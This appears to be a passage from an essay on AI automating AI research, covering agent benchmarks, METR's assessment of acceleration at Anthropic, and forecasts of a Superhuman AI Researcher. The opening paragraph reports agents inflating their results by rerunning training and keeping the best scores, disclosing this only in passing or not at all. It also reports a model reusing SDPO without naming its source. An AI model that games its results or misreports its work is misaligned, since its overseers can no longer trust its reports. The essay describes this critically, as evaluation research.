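Both agents made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If luck alone gives a useless method's score a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points, so more attempts make the result more misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them, so Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

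Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Because these models had trouble even when they knew the idea, part of the agents' difficulty was in carrying it out.

This test covered one discovery, and matching a method that people chose to publish is hard. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good as SDPO on demand. But a forecast in which AI replaces the best researchers depends on AI matching such methods regularly.

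### Questions without a score

Most research questions don't come with a score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the usual tests of AI researchers cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. To test open-ended research, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work.

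The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question, though they also know better than most referees what a good answer requires. The outcome fits the results from the society of 936 agents, whose papers were much weaker on new ideas than on execution.

Researchers also have to choose which research to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs, luck could account for much of the model's lead over guessing. When Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

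A small weakness in judgement matters more when there are many proposals. Suppose a company runs a knockout contest among 64 ideas, and the judge picks the better idea in each pair 77 per cent of the time. The best idea has to win six rounds, so it wins the contest 21 per cent of the time (0.77^6). If the judge is right 60 per cent of the time, it wins 5 per cent of contests. AI can produce many more than 64 ideas, but a poor judge will reject most of the good ones.

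The most important difference between the successes and the failures seems to be whether the agents had a measurable goal. Chen and colleagues' agents could see whether a change had worked, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The SDPO test shows that a score is not enough. Agents also need to be able to make enough attempts without using many resources, a score that luck doesn't easily distort, and a problem they can solve by adapting known methods.

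Measurable goals can also lead to false confidence in safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research step by step, even with agents that aren't trying to sabotage it, could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", meaning arguments that a system is safe when it is not. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure. If nobody has learned to measure a dangerous failure, agents would have no score to improve, and good scores on other failures might make it easier to overlook.

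### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Tests of single projects can't show how much AI helps a whole company. To study that, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It examined internal performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR estimated that, on tasks with clear answers, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

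The figure of two is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The case for a faster trend depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

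Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, so readers can't check the point that matters most to sceptics.

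### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, which the group urges them to do.

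A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI researchers could get there by being better, more numerous, or both, so the definition lets quantity make up for quality. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

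Their earlier forecasts had moved much less. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is a system so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

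METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in November. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (A doubling in which AI accounts for 80 per cent of the effect gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

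Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If the speedup came only from extra researchers and λ were 0.5, the company would need 2.9 times as many researchers. It would need even more if its computing for experiments stayed fixed.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
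| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up from each point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
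| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods use evidence about Anthropic, and several depend directly on METR's estimate, so six answers that agree may be worth only one or two independent ones. If the speed-up estimate is wrong, most of the dates will be wrong too.

The full model's date is early partly because fitting a 1.7-fold speed-up usually requires assuming that AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. That assumption seems inconsistent with the TASTE results. The two can be reconciled if Anthropic's internal models have much better taste than public ones, or if choosing between safety proposals is unusually hard for AI. Otherwise, either something other than taste caused the speed-up, or the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks.

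The speed-up would also be much less surprising if the lower estimates are right. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### A sceptic's answer

Tadepalli first defended METR's findings but later doubted the conclusions people drew from them. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, having twice as much compute for experiments as expected would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Other causes would then have to account for a speedup of about 1.6 times instead of 2.

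Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably bought more computing, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run. This is a reasonable guess about a well-run company, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic bought. If Anthropic did buy more, some of the increase would be an indirect effect of AI, since AI had made the extra computing worth buying. The purchase would still weaken the forecast, because a company can't keep doubling its chips as easily as it can copy software.

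Another objection is that AI may speed up researchers less than they report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12-fold. Tadepalli argues that even a seven-fold speed-up is implausible, because Anthropic would then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its computing for experiments, than lose its best AI. People who finish one task in a fifth of the usual time may forget the work that AI didn't speed up.

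OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40 per cent of the team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The formula with λ = 0.5 gives about the same speed-up, since the remaining 60 per cent of the staff would have to work 1.29 times as fast to keep up.

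This is a useful check on the polls, but it compares new AI with older AI. Researchers were already using GPT-5.2, so if it helped them at all, their total gain from AI must be larger than 1.3. Researchers may also be poor judges of how many colleagues they could spare. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was probably higher than the survey implies, though far below the figures in the polls.

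Google DeepMind's recent progress is weaker evidence for the sceptics. Tadepalli notes that the company's new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders, which would be odd if better internal AI gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive and growing advantage. But we can't tell from public models how far apart the companies' internal models are.

The most important objection is that automating AI research might not quickly lead to automating everything else. METR studied only how AI affects AI research. An AI that was superhuman at designing training methods might still need years of data from hospitals, factories or law firms before it could match the best people there. If such data are a bottleneck, AI research could be automated in 2027, as forecast, but other work much later. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not claim to have settled it.

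Someone can accept some of these limits and expect fast progress anyway. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models still lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive at work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. A company could estimate λ directly by giving similar research teams different numbers of agents but the same computing for experiments, then measuring how much faster the teams with more agents made progress. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If a few essential tasks stayed near 0 while the others reached 5, those few would be the bottlenecks that sceptics expect.
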